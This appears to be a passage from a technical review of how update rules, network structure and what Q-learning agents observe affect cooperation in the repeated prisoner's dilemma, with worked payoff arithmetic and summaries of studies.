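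A small change in who competes with whom moves the limit or removes it. If the revising agent may also keep its own action, with a probability that depends on its own payoff, the ratio must exceed k + 2, because defectors at the edge of a cluster earn well and are slow to change. For four neighbours, the bound falls to b < 1/5.

"Birth-death" updating reverses the order. An agent from anywhere in the population reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that selection then never favours cooperation, however small b is. The cooperator and defector competing at the border are now neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector also gets help from the cooperator it is competing with. They therefore receive the same amount of help, but only the cooperator gives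 up payoff to help others.

The Fermi rule does no better when selection is weak. In *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) find that when agents compare payoffs with one neighbour at a time, cooperation cannot gain an advantage on any network. This is consistent with the surviving clusters in Szabó and Tőke's model, where agents responded strongly to payoff differences and played the weak dilemma.

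### Judging one's own payoff

An agent with an aspiration rule compares its payoff with a target, its aspiration level, and is more likely to switch the further its payoff falls short. In a pair, a strict version with a target between 0 and 1 is the same as win-stay, lose-shift, because payoffs of 1 and 1 + b meet the target while 0 and −b do not. On a network, an agent receives one combined payoff from all its neighbours and cannot respond to any of them individually.

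Zhou and colleagues prove a strikingly general result about such agents under weak selection. On any network, whatever the agents' targets and however each translates a shortfall into a chance of switching, cooperators outnumber defectors on average only if

$$R + S > T + P$$

With the payoffs used here, that means 1 − b > 1 + b, which is false for every positive b. Wu and Zhou (2018) had already proved in *Individualised aspiration dynamics* that differences between agents' targets do not change the outcome on regular networks, where every agent has the same number of neighbours.

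The proof starts from the case where payoffs have no influence. Agents then switch at random and independently, so no clusters form, and on average half of any agent's neighbours cooperate, whether or not the agent does. Cooperating earns (1 − b)/2 per neighbour and defecting earns (1 + b)/2. Once payoffs have a slight influence, agents are therefore a little more content when they defect.

The corresponding condition for death-birth updating shows what copying adds. With four neighbours, Ohtsuki and colleagues' formulas imply that a lone cooperator is likelier to take over than a lone defector if

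$$5R + 3S > 3T + 5P$$

Copying successful neighbours puts more weight on R and P, the payoffs when both players use the same strategy, and this allows cooperation when b < 1/3. An aspiration rule weights all four payoffs equally.

| Rule, with four neighbours and weak selection | How an agent comes to change | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | It takes over a neighbour's action, with high earners preferred | b < 1/3 |
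| Imitation | The same, but its own action competes too | b < 1/5 |
| Birth-death | A high earner's copy replaces it | never |
| Fermi | It compares payoffs with one random neighbour | never |
| Aspiration | It compares its own payoff with a target | never, if the target is the same for both actions |

At b = 0.2, then, only death-birth updating favours cooperation. Imitation is exactly at its limit.

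As an exception to the last row, cooperators can outnumber defectors if agents have a higher payoff target when they defect than when they cooperate. With these payoffs, Zhou and colleagues' condition requires the target for defecting to exceed the target for cooperating by more than b.

Under aspiration rules, defectors have only a tiny majority when selection is weak, because agents then switch strategies almost at random. With b = 0.2, a selection strength of 0.01 and a standard S-shaped switching function, the same theory predicts that about 49.98% of agents cooperate. By contrast, a population of imitators without mutation ends up all cooperators or all defectors, and cooperation cannot return once there are no cooperators left to copy.

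For the same reason, the inward-looking rule can produce more cooperation when there is no network. *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate* (2018) finds that in a large well-mixed population playing the prisoner's dilemma, imitation drives cooperators to extinction, whereas ordinary aspiration rules lead to a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. If everyone defects, everyone earns 0, so any agent with a target above 0 is dissatisfied and likely to try cooperating. The paper also proposes a rule in which satisfied agents defect and unsatisfied ones cooperate, and finds that it can lead to almost full cooperation. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) also studies well-mixed populations and finds that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma increases with the aspiration level, though not in proportion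 to it. When agents respond strongly to their payoffs, the population can settle at several different levels of cooperation or get stuck in one state.

*Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) compares copying others with judging one's own payoff in well-mixed populations under weak selection. The two rules can favour different actions in games with more than two players, but in two-player games they always favour the same one, which in the prisoner's dilemma is defection. So for the prisoner's dilemma, the extra cooperation from copying in the table above comes from combining it with a network.

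### Seeing what neighbours do but not what they earn

An agent that uses myopic best response looks at what its neighbours did last time and works out which action would have earned it more. The rule is "myopic" because the agent does not consider how its neighbours might react. It is common in economics, and *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses it. The rule is neighbour-aware because the agent observes all its neighbours' actions, although it never looks at their payoffs.

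Observing neighbours in this way does not promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting yields a payoff b higher per neighbour whatever the neighbours did. Each agent therefore defects as soon as it revises its strategy, like Szabó and Szolnoki's selfish players.

In two related games, the best response depends on what one's partner does. In the stag hunt (T < 1, S < 0), it is to do the same, and in the snowdrift game (T > 1, S > 0), it is to do the opposite. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated best response in these games and the prisoner's dilemma on lattices and on random, small-world and scale-free networks. When half the agents cooperated at the start, the outcome was practically the same on every network as in a population where everyone plays everyone.

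Copying gave quite different results from best response. When agents compared payoffs with a random neighbour and copied only higher earners (the "replicator rule"), lattices greatly increased cooperation in the stag hunt but reduced it in the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a network made a significant difference only if agents copied the best-earning neighbour. Best response thus produced more cooperation than the replicator rule in the snowdrift game and less in the stag hunt. Roca and colleagues use this difference to resolve a disagreement about the snowdrift game on lattices. One team reported in 2004 that the lattice inhibits cooperation, and another reported in 2005 that cooperation persists even when the cost of cooperating is high. Both sets of simulations were correct, but the first team used the replicator rule and the second team used best response.

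Clusters can also matter under best response if cooperators and defectors start in unequal numbers. In a stag hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2 on a lattice where each agent has eight neighbours, a defector on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours. Cooperating would earn it 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0 and defecting earns 0.6, so it keeps defecting. If the border has a kink, the defector there has four cooperating neighbours. Cooperating would earn it 1.6 and defecting only 0.8, so it switches, and the kink moves to the next agent. When a third of the agents cooperated at first, cooperation won over about twice as large a range of payoffs on lattices as in a well-mixed population. When two thirds did, the lattice hindered cooperation to the same extent. This cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better reply however many neighbours cooperate.

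Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared seven update rules in the same simulations. They wanted to know why networks strongly affected cooperation in models but had little effect in large experiments, where people seemed to respond to their neighbours' actions and not to their neighbours' earnings. Each agent adjusted its probability of cooperating by one of the rules. The simulations used artificial networks of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours on average, and two real networks, one of email contacts at a university and one of users of encryption software. One of the payoff settings, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, corresponds exactly to b = 0.5.

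| Rule | What the agent knows about neighbours | Cooperation at b = 0.5 | Does the network matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the best; death-birth | Behaviour and payoffs | Survives on fixed networks, not in a well-mixed population | Yes |
| Fermi; proportional imitation | Behaviour and payoffs | Mostly none; a little on networks with hubs | Yes |
| Voter model (copy a random neighbour) | Behaviour | Stays near the initial 0.5 on average | No |
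| Best response | Behaviour | None | No |
| Aspiration-based learning, target between 0 and 1 | Nothing | 0.3 to 0.4 | No |

Hubs help cooperation because an agent with many neighbours plays many games and collects a high total payoff. It is copied by its neighbours and rarely copies them back, so a hub that cooperates ends up surrounded by cooperators.

The network mattered only for agents who compared payoffs, so an advantage for imitation over an inward-looking rule is not evidence that observing neighbours' *actions* promotes cooperation. Agents that observed only actions either drifted, as in the voter model, or defected, as under best response. The learners, who observed nothing about their neighbours, cooperated more than the best-responders, who saw every neighbour's action. This comparison does not isolate the effect of information, because the two rules also process payoffs differently.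 The learner repeats whatever satisfied it, whereas the best-responder calculates which action would have given a higher payoff, and in this game that is always defection.

The learners' cooperation also depended on their target. With a target above R, they were dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation, but far more so with mutual defection, and they ended up cooperating about half the time. When the targets adapted to recent payoffs, they settled between P and R, and the network still made no difference.

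### Clusters among agents that never look

Cimini and Sánchez's conclusion that network reciprocity is absent whenever agents ignore their neighbours' payoffs is too strong. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) used a similar aspiration-based learner and varied both the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours, which the earlier simulations had not explored together. They placed 100 agents on a ring. The agents either kept their places or were shuffled at random after every round so that clusters could not last.

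Agents with two neighbours cooperated more when they kept their places if the ratio was 6 (equivalent to b = 0.2), but not if it was 2. The advantage shrank as the number of neighbours grew. Ezaki and Masuda would expect no effect in Cimini and Sánchez's setting, which has a ratio of 3 and about ten neighbours.

A cluster of cooperators can hold together even when agents don't observe their neighbours. In the main simulations, a cooperator paid 1 per neighbour, and agents aimed for an average payoff of 1. At a ratio of 6, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns (6 − 2)/2 = 2, which exceeds its target and makes it more inclined to cooperate again. Two adjacent cooperators therefore keep each other satisfied regardless of what their outer neighbours do. Two adjacent defectors, with defectors beyond them, earn 0 and become more inclined to cooperate. At a ratio of 2, a cooperator with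 one cooperating neighbour would earn 0 and become less inclined to cooperate, and one with two cooperating neighbours would only just reach the target.

These results cover the first 25 rounds, in agents that began with an 80% inclination to cooperate. They show that clusters can slow the decline of cooperation, but are weaker evidence of where it finally settles. They are compatible with the theorem of Zhou and colleagues because it applies when payoffs barely influence behaviour, whereas Ezaki and Masuda's agents respond to payoffs strongly enough for satisfied neighbours to keep behaving as they do.

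Copying and self-evaluation also differ in memory, which is separate from who observes whom. *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies* (Wang, Szalay and colleagues, 2007) compared Q-learners, who relied on their own experience, with agents who copied the neighbour that had earned most in the last round. The payoffs were R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with T up to 6. Copying left almost no cooperation once T exceeded 4.5. The Q-learners' cooperation stayed fairly stable up to the highest values of T and was about the same on small-world and scale-free networks.

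Wang and colleagues then gave imitators the kind of memory and randomness that Q-learners already had. Imitators now judged neighbours by their accumulated payoffs from all past rounds, and they occasionally did the opposite of the neighbour they had chosen. The longer memory raised cooperation, and the randomness made cooperation depend less on the network. With both changes, imitators cooperated more than Q-learners when the temptation T was below 3.8, but Q-learners still cooperated more at high temptations. Much of the Q-learners' original lead therefore came from memory and experimentation rather than from judging their own payoffs.

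Recent models often mix the two approaches. Mangold and colleagues, for example, let Q-learners choose to copy the best-earning neighbour. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues describe a public goods model in which agents use Q-learning to decide whether to take part and copy others to decide what to do once they join. They also report that, under reinforcement learning, spatial reciprocity, in which cooperators benefit from forming clusters, emerged only when the neighbours an agent played with overlapped with those it learned from.

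## Do two learners cooperate more when each sees the other's last action?

Zheng, Ding and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of how seeing a partner's actions affects cooperation. Their study, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, compared pairs of Q-learners that differed only in whose last action their tables recorded. Pairs in which each agent saw the other's last action cooperated less than pairs in which each saw only its own.

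### Three pairs of learners

All the agents use the same learning settings (α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01) and start with a random action and random table entries between 0 and 1. In one pair, each agent looks up its partner's last action. In another, each looks up its own. In the third, one agent looks up its own last action and the other looks up its partner's, so both respond to the same agent's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues let each pair play 300 million rounds before measuring how much it cooperated.

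| Pair | Cooperation level as b rises | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the partner's action | Unstable even at small b, absent at b = 0.2 | Cooperation does not last |
| Both see their own action | Near 1 up to b ≈ 0.22, near 1 or near 0 depending on the start up to b ≈ 0.32, then near 0 | The pair stays where it settles |
| One of each | Below the own-action pair until b ≈ 0.26, above it afterwards | The pair keeps switching between cooperation and defection |

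At small b, the cooperation levels of the partner-action pairs clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1. A level of 0.5 would result if one agent exploited the other or if they took turns. As b rose, the clusters at 0.5 and 1 shrank and mutual defection took over. The own-action pairs avoided mutual defection until b reached 0.22, where a cooperator's partner gained only about 5.5 times what the cooperator lost. Some avoided it until b reached 0.32, where the partner gained about four times what the cooperator lost.

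The mixed pair was the quickest to cooperate, reaching full cooperation about ten times sooner than the own-action pair across the range of b. According to the paper's introduction, it also cooperated the most, but that holds only above b ≈ 0.26, where neither pair cooperates much. At b = 0.3, the mixed pair's cooperation level was about 0.25 and the own-action pair's about 0.15.

### What an agent learns from one defection

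A single update shows the difference between the two kinds of table. Suppose b = 0.2 and a pair has cooperated for so long that each agent values cooperation at 10. One agent now defects by chance while its partner cooperates, and the defector earns 1.2.

If the agent's rows record its partner's action, its next row is "partner cooperated". That is the row it was already in, and it is worth 10. The agent therefore moves its entry for defecting towards

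$$1.2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10.2$$

which is more than the 10 it expects from cooperating. An entry that started at 5 would pass 10 after 31 such defections. An agent with ε = 0.01 defects by chance about once in 200 rounds, so this would take roughly 6,200 rounds.

If the agent's rows record its own action, its next row is "I defected". Let V be the higher of the two entries in that row. The agent moves its entry for defecting towards 1.2 + 0.9V, which is below 10 as long as V is below about 9.78.

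The same comparison works for other values of b and γ. Write V_C for the value of the row an agent reaches by cooperating and V_D for the value of the row it reaches by defecting. Against a cooperating partner, defection looks worse if

$$1 + b + \gamma V_D < 1 + \gamma V_C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V_C - V_D > \frac{b}{\gamma}$$

An own-action learner can satisfy this condition because its two actions lead to different rows. At b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the gap between the rows must exceed 0.22. A partner-action learner can never satisfy the condition, because its next row depends only on what the partner has just done. V_C and V_D are therefore equal, and in each update defection is better by b, as in a one-round game, however much the agent values the future.

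The condition also suggests why own-action learners need a high discount factor. At γ = 0.5, lasting cooperation is worth only 2, but the gap has to exceed 0.4. When Zheng and colleagues varied the learning rate α and the discount factor γ at b = 0.2, the own-action and mixed pairs reached cooperation levels of around 0.8, mostly where α was low and γ was high. The partner-action pair did not cooperate at any combination they tried.

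A partner's retaliation does not correct a partner-action learner's mistake. A tit-for-tat partner defects in the round after the agent's chance defection, but by then the agent is cooperating again. The agent earns −0.2 and lowers its entry for *cooperating* with a partner who has just cooperated, so it attributes the punishment to cooperation and the earlier gain to defection. If the "partner defected" row is worth 9, the entry for cooperating falls from 10 to 9.79.

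### Why cooperation breaks down in one pair and recovers in the other

Zheng and colleagues trace what happens when two partner-action learners, A and B, start out preferring to cooperate whatever the other did. Chance defections gradually raise the value each learner assigns to defecting after the other has cooperated, until one of them, say A, prefers to do so. A then defects in every round. B goes on cooperating for a while, because it still prefers to cooperate after a defection, but it keeps earning −0.2 and eventually defects too. The roles then reverse, and B exploits A. In the end neither agent prefers to cooperate, whatever the other did.

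When B finally defects, A has little chance to learn that exploiting a cooperator lowers its later payoffs. In the first such round, A earns 0 and lowers its entry for defecting on a cooperator, but only by a tenth of the difference. After that, A is in the "partner defected" row, so further losses lower only the entries there. The inflated entry in the other row does not change, so when B cooperates again, A defects again.

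When an own-action learner defects by chance, it moves to the "I defected" row of its table. In a pair with established cooperation, that row favours cooperating, so the learner cooperates again in the next round. Zheng and colleagues attribute the stability of these pairs to this readiness to cooperate after defecting.

That explanation is incomplete, though. An agent that cooperates after a chance defection earns 1 and returns to a row worth 10, so it revises the value of cooperating in the "I defected" row towards 10. Once this value passes 9.78, defection becomes attractive. Something must lower this value again, and under the update rule the partner's own learning can do so.

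Suppose both agents value cooperation at 10 if they have just cooperated and at 9.9 if they have just defected. B values defecting after cooperating at 9.9, but A's value for it has crept up to 10.01. So A defects on purpose, as it were, and the following happens:

1. B earns −0.2, and its entry for cooperating drops from 10 to 9.88. That is below its 9.9 for defecting, so B defects in the next round, just as A goes back to cooperating.
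2. The agents now defect in turns. Whenever one of them cooperates after its own defection, it meets a defection and earns −0.2. Within five rounds, both value cooperation after a defection at less than 9.7.
3. Defecting on a cooperator now leads to a less valuable row, so its value falls as well. The value of cooperating after cooperation falls more slowly, because the agents rarely use that entry.
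4. Within a few dozen rounds, cooperating after cooperation again has the higher value for both agents, and mutual cooperation resumes. Cooperation after a defection is by then worth only about 9.1.

Raising that value from 9.1 back above 9.78 would take another 14 chance defections, or about 2,800 rounds. If the example is typical, the pair loses a few dozen rounds of steady cooperation every few thousand, which is compatible with a measured cooperation level near 1. The example does not explain why cooperation comes to depend on the starting conditions at b ≈ 0.22 and disappears at b ≈ 0.32, and those two values come only from the simulations.

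Own-action learners take much longer to start cooperating than to resume it. When both agents defect, they earn 0, so the value of defecting falls until one of them tries cooperating. But a lone cooperator earns −0.2 and gives its partner 1.2, which strengthens the partner's preference for defecting. The pair escapes mutual defection only when both cooperate in the same round. Each cooperates by chance about once in 200 rounds, so both do so together about once in 40,000. After that, each agent cooperates after defecting and defects after cooperating. Further exploration puts them out of step, and they take turns exploiting and punishing each other until each has learned to cooperate again after cooperating. The pair has to go through all these steps unless its random starting tables already favour cooperation.

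### Exploitation, punishment and repair in the mixed pair

Zheng and colleagues use M (for "me") for the agent that looks up its own last action and Y (for "you") for the agent that looks up its partner's last action. When M and Y are partners, both look up M's last action.

In the mixed pair, each agent has the information it needs to predict the other, because M's last action determines both agents' next moves, apart from exploration and changes in their tables. In the own-action pair, each agent looks up its own last action, but its partner's next move depends on what the partner did. In the partner-action pair, each agent looks up its partner's last action, but the partner's next move depends on what the agent did. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mixed pair's much faster coordination to its shared state.

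If Y always played tit-for-tat, M could find a best reply from its own last action alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, computes that reply with ordinary single-agent methods. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.6, the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. At b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the same method shows that M should cooperate whether it last cooperated or defected. After M has cooperated, cooperating again is worth 10 and defecting is worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 8.8 = 9.12, where 8.8 is the value of cooperating after a defection.

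Y, however, does not stay with tit-for-tat. Zheng and colleagues follow a run at b = 0.2 in which Y begins with tit-for-tat's preferences and M prefers to defect in both rows. The pair passes through these phases:

| Phase | If M has just cooperated | If M has just defected | Average payoff (M, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | M defects, Y cooperates | M cooperates, Y defects | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mutual cooperation | Both cooperate | (does not arise without exploration) | 1, 1 |
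| Exploitation | M cooperates, Y defects | (does not arise without exploration) | −0.2, 1.2 |
| Punishment | Both defect | M cooperates, Y defects | −0.1, 0.6 |
| Collapse | (does not arise without exploration) | Both defect | 0, 0 |

At first both agents defect and earn nothing, until M tries cooperating after its own defection and they begin taking turns cooperating. If this lasted forever, M would value this pattern at 5.37 whenever it had just cooperated. If M then happened to cooperate again, it would earn 1 from a cooperating Y and stay in the same row, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 5.37 = 5.83. So M learns to keep cooperating, and the pair reaches mutual cooperation.

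Y now has the same problem as any partner-action learner. When it defects by chance, M has just cooperated, so Y's next row is still "partner cooperated" and defection is credited with 10.2. M gains less from its own chance defections because Y retaliates. Y is therefore the first to prefer defection and begins to exploit M.

M keeps cooperating while it is exploited, as long as its value for cooperating exceeds its value for defecting. Each exploited round lowers the value of cooperating, from 10 to 9.88 in the first round and by slightly less in each later one. If M's value for defecting is 9.12, it switches to defecting after eight rounds. If M has rarely tried defecting and its value for it is still 5, it switches after 54.

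M then starts to alternate between defecting and cooperating. Y defects throughout, so it earns 1.2 in the half of the rounds when M cooperates and nothing in the others. Y's value for defecting falls below its value for cooperating, which has hardly changed since both players were cooperating, and Y returns to cooperating. Zheng and colleagues describe this as punishment, though M is only choosing the action with the higher value in each row of its table.

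The sequence repeats many times, during which the pair's average cooperation level stays above 0.8. But while punishing Y, M cooperates every second round, after its own defection, and earns −0.2, so the value it assigns to this choice falls with each episode. Eventually M prefers to defect again after a defection. The next time Y exploits it, M defects and keeps defecting, and both agents end up defecting in every round.

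To recover, the two agents again have to cooperate by chance in the same round. This time M exploits first, and Y stops cooperating in response. After a long period of alternating exploitation and punishment, both agents again prefer to cooperate after M has cooperated, so mutual cooperation returns as soon as M cooperates. The own-action pair does not collapse repeatedly in this way, because when either agent defects, it changes the row it looks up next.

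### Cooperation without an equilibrium

At these settings, equilibrium theory predicts defection in all three pairs when agents make mistakes. In the mixed pair, Y is the one with a reason to defect, because M's rule ignores what Y does. The prediction holds for the partner-action pair, and, as the theory implies, Y is the agent that upsets cooperation in the mixed pair. For the own-action pair, the prediction is wrong up to b ≈ 0.22.

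Against a partner whose rule stays fixed, an own-action learner does behave as predicted. If the partner always cooperates and b = 0.2, the learner's chance defections go unpunished, so it eventually values defecting on a cooperator at more than 10. It then begins to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth about 11.05. Eventually it defects twice in a row by chance, and it can then learn that constant defection is worth 12.

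A learner does not have that time when its partner is also learning. In the worked example, A exploited B, and the loss changed the values in B's table, so B stopped cooperating one round later.

Banchio and Mantegazza call a mechanism of this kind "spontaneous coupling" and explain it for learners with no states. While both agents cooperate, each estimates the value of cooperating with a cooperator. Through exploration, one agent finds that defecting on a cooperator yields a higher payoff and switches, and the other soon follows. Both then learn that defecting against a defector yields little. Because they now seldom cooperate, they hardly revise their estimate of cooperation, which still reflects the time when both were cooperating and so leads them to cooperate again.

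The learners explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's payoffs depend on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza conclude that the agents should cooperate most of the time but never settle on cooperation permanently, since such algorithms always learn the best reply to a partner that has stopped changing. Zheng and colleagues observe alternating exploitation and punishment between own-action learners, which looks like the same mechanism with a second row of values. The second row helps because it lets an agent assign a lower value to the situation that follows its own defection.

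Spontaneous coupling depends on agents learning slowly about actions they rarely take. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the coupling disappears if an algorithm updates its estimates of all actions at the same speed, for instance because it also works out what the other action would have earned. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that knew what its partner had done could work this out, so more information about the partner could remove the errors that keep two learners cooperating.

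Economists who study pricing algorithms have raised a related objection to evidence of cooperation between learners. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, Abada and Lambin trace cooperative patterns to exploration that fades over time, and suggest that apparent reward and punishment may be an artefact of learning. Exploration never fades in the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, so fading exploration cannot have left their agents stuck on a cooperative outcome. Their cooperation is still a product of learning in a broader sense, because it would not last if only one agent kept learning.

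### How far the result carries

Most of the evidence comes from one research group's work on two players with a narrow set of learning parameters. Zheng and colleagues varied α and γ only at b = 0.2 and kept the exploration rate, ε, at 0.01. The exploration rate deserves a separate test because it determines how often an agent tries defecting against a cooperator and how often two defectors cooperate in the same round. The chance of the latter rises with the square of ε, so doubling ε would quadruple it, but would also disturb established cooperation more often.

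The own-action pair's dependence on its starting point between b ≈ 0.22 and b ≈ 0.32 may also disappear in longer runs. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that learners who see both actions and never stop exploring can move between any two pairs of rules in which each rule is a best reply to something, provided the learning rate is low enough. If own-action learners behave similarly, a pair that seems settled would eventually switch to other rules, even if 300 million rounds are too few to see it.

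No independent replication of the three-pair comparison seems to exist yet. The closest extension comes from the same group. Ku and colleagues placed Q-learners on a lattice and, in one condition, used a single neighbour's last action as each learner's state. At b = 0.1 these agents defected persistently and cooperated only when they explored. This matches the result for the partner-action pair, but the lattice set-up adds an obstacle to cooperation. Each agent draws its neighbour at random from the four nearest, so it may be playing with an agent that is observing a third and cannot reciprocate.

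A different group, Wang, Li and Ma, compared learners that remember only their partner's recent actions with learners that remember both players' actions. Those that remembered only the partner's actions cooperated less. Remembering more rounds reduced their cooperation further, but increased cooperation among learners that remembered both players' actions. Compressing the partner's record into a count reduced the harm. These findings support the view that a partner's actions are a poor guide without one's own, but the study did not include learners that see only their own actions, so it cannot confirm that such learners would do better.

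The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues criticises own-action states. It cites the three-pair comparison as evidence that what agents perceive affects how cooperation develops, but does not mention that the own-action pair cooperated more than the partner-action pair.

Research on pricing offers a partial counterexample. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), sellers use Q-learning to set prices and do not all update at the same time. Cooperating here means keeping prices high, at the customers' expense. Sellers were more likely to collude when they saw a rival's current price than when they saw only its average price since their own last update. Both kinds of seller observed the rival, so the study compares the quality of information about the rival rather than self-regarding and neighbour-aware rules. Sellers that saw the current price could also react while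 it was still in force, whereas the agents of Zheng and colleagues move simultaneously and can respond only to the previous round.

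## What happens when learners see both actions, or none?

To follow win-stay, lose-shift, a learner needs the joint state, which records both players' actions and gives its table one row for each pair. A stateless learner can only prefer one action over the other, so it has no way to sustain cooperation under repeated-game theory. In simulations both kinds of learner often cooperate, but only the joint-state learners do so by a rule that the theory describes.

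### How four rows help

In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave two Q-learners the joint state, using the same payoffs as here, with b = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. They varied the learning rate α and the discount factor γ, running each combination 50 times.

Pairs with a low learning rate α and a high γ cooperated at a high level, while those with a high α and a low γ always defected. When both were low, pairs spent some time in mutual cooperation and some in mutual defection. When α was 0.9, pairs almost never cooperated, even at γ = 0.9. One agent earned noticeably more than the other only near the borders between these parameter ranges.

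In the cooperative region, the learners behaved like win-stay, lose-shift players. For such players at γ = 0.9, defecting once on a cooperator is worth 9.3 and cooperating is worth 10. A joint-state learner's table has a separate row for having just defected on a cooperator, and that row is worth only 9 because the partner retaliates. An own-action table has a single row for having defected, whatever the partner did, and this row gains value whenever the learner cooperates again unpunished. A partner-action table has no row for the learner's own defection.

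Ding and colleagues find that players become tolerant of defection before cooperation collapses. A possible explanation follows from the same arithmetic. If the victim cooperates again instead of retaliating, the defector can return straight to mutual cooperation. The row after its defection is then worth 10, so exploiting a cooperator is worth 10.2, the same as for a partner-action learner.

The arithmetic also suggests why a high learning rate is harmful. When a partner defects by chance, the victim lowers its value for cooperating after mutual cooperation from 10 towards −0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.9. At α = 0.1 the value drops to 9.79, which is still above the 9.3 for defecting. At α = 0.5 it drops to 8.95, so the victim now prefers defection. A single accident causes this switch at any α above 1/3. This fits the simulations, in which cooperation was fairly steady at α = 0.1 but lower and much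 more volatile at α = 0.5.

### Stability, starting points and luck

Seeing both actions makes win-stay, lose-shift possible, but always defecting remains an equilibrium. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) asked what leads learners to one rather than the other. Their agents use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning values the next row by its higher entry, while Expected SARSA uses the average of the row's entries, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action.

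They began with stability. With the payoffs used here, their condition for win-stay, lose-shift reduces to

$$\gamma > \frac{b}{(1-\epsilon)^2}$$

At b = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 the discount factor has to exceed only about 0.25, so stability is rarely the obstacle.

Reaching win-stay, lose-shift is harder. Barfuss and Meylahn removed the randomness from learning by letting each agent update on its average experience under the current pair of rules. When agents jumped to the best reply (α = 1), at most one starting point in 64 led to win-stay, lose-shift. With slower learning, up to 40–50% of random starting tables did, as long as α and ε were both below about 0.1. These calculations used γ = 0.99 and somewhat different payoffs, such as T = 1.5 and S = −0.2.

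Barfuss and Meylahn then restored the randomness by having agents learn from samples of a few thousand rounds at a time. The share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift climbed above 80%, while the shares using grim and always defect first rose and then shrank. They suggest that chance fluctuations dislodge pairs from those two rules more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. The agents had the same information in all these analyses, but the share that reached the cooperative rule ranged from under 2% to over 80%, depending on how they learned.

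High cooperation also took a long time to appear. Agents that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds, and agents that learned from samples needed about a tenth as many.

### A way out of constant defection

Two defectors face an obstacle to cooperation, because the first to try it earns −b. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners can get from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, but in a setting that largely removes this obstacle. Their two agents share one table (self-play). If they start from mutual defection and never explore, they always act alike, so neither ever cooperates alone.

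The agents also need "optimistic" starting values, higher than mutual defection can justify. Bertrand and colleagues suggest obtaining suitable values by first letting the agents act at random. At b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, a learner whose partner cooperates half the time comes to value defecting at 6 and cooperating at 5.8 in every row. It prefers to defect, but both values are far above 0, which is what permanent mutual defection is worth. Suppose exploration now stops, α is 0.1 and both agents have just defected:

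1. They keep defecting and earn nothing, so the value of defecting after mutual defection falls by 1% per round. After four rounds it is 5.76, and cooperating, at 5.8, looks better.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after everything else. Bertrand and colleagues call this rule "lose-shift". It makes the pair alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
3. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation, they earn 0, so the value of doing so sinks. After the fourth time it has gone from 6 to 5.77.
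4. Cooperating after mutual cooperation, still valued at 5.8, is now the better choice as well. The shared table holds win-stay, lose-shift after 12 rounds.

With these payoffs, the theorem requires the value of cooperating to start between 0 and 4.74 after mutual defection, and between 4.74 and 10 after mutual cooperation. Defecting after mutual cooperation would be worth 4.74 if the pair followed lose-shift forever. These limits are sufficient but not all necessary, since the example works with a starting value of 5.8 in both rows. The lower limit of 0 matters because the value of defecting sinks towards 0 but never passes it, so agents that value cooperation at less than 0 never try it. Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore, if the learning rate is small enough.

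The transition is much easier in self-play than with two separate learners. If each agent had its own table, one would usually change its preference before the other, cooperate alone and learn from the loss. The proof therefore shows that the transition is possible, but not that independent learners will make it.

Starting values may matter less for independent learners that keep exploring. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated pairs of joint-state Q-learners with learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. The border between payoffs that led to cooperation and those that led to defection held for both optimistic and pessimistic starting values. In these simulations, the incentive to cooperate had to be clearly stronger than an equilibrium requires. The payoff for being exploited helped determine where the border lay, although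 it does not affect whether two grim players have a reason to keep cooperating.

### How much of the time do they cooperate?

Meylahn and Schäfer tried to use how easily learners abandon each equilibrium to predict the share of time that exploring pairs spend on each combination of rules.

A learner abandons a rule when the two entries in some row change order. This is likeliest in the row where they are closest together, so Meylahn and Schäfer compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under always defect. With the payoffs used here and very little exploration, the comparison is simple. For a win-stay, lose-shift player, cooperating beats defecting by γ − b after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and defecting beats cooperating by γ + b in the other two rows. For a player facing constant defection, defecting is better by b in every row. Win-stay, lose-shift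 has the larger minimum if γ − b > b, or

$$\gamma > 2b$$

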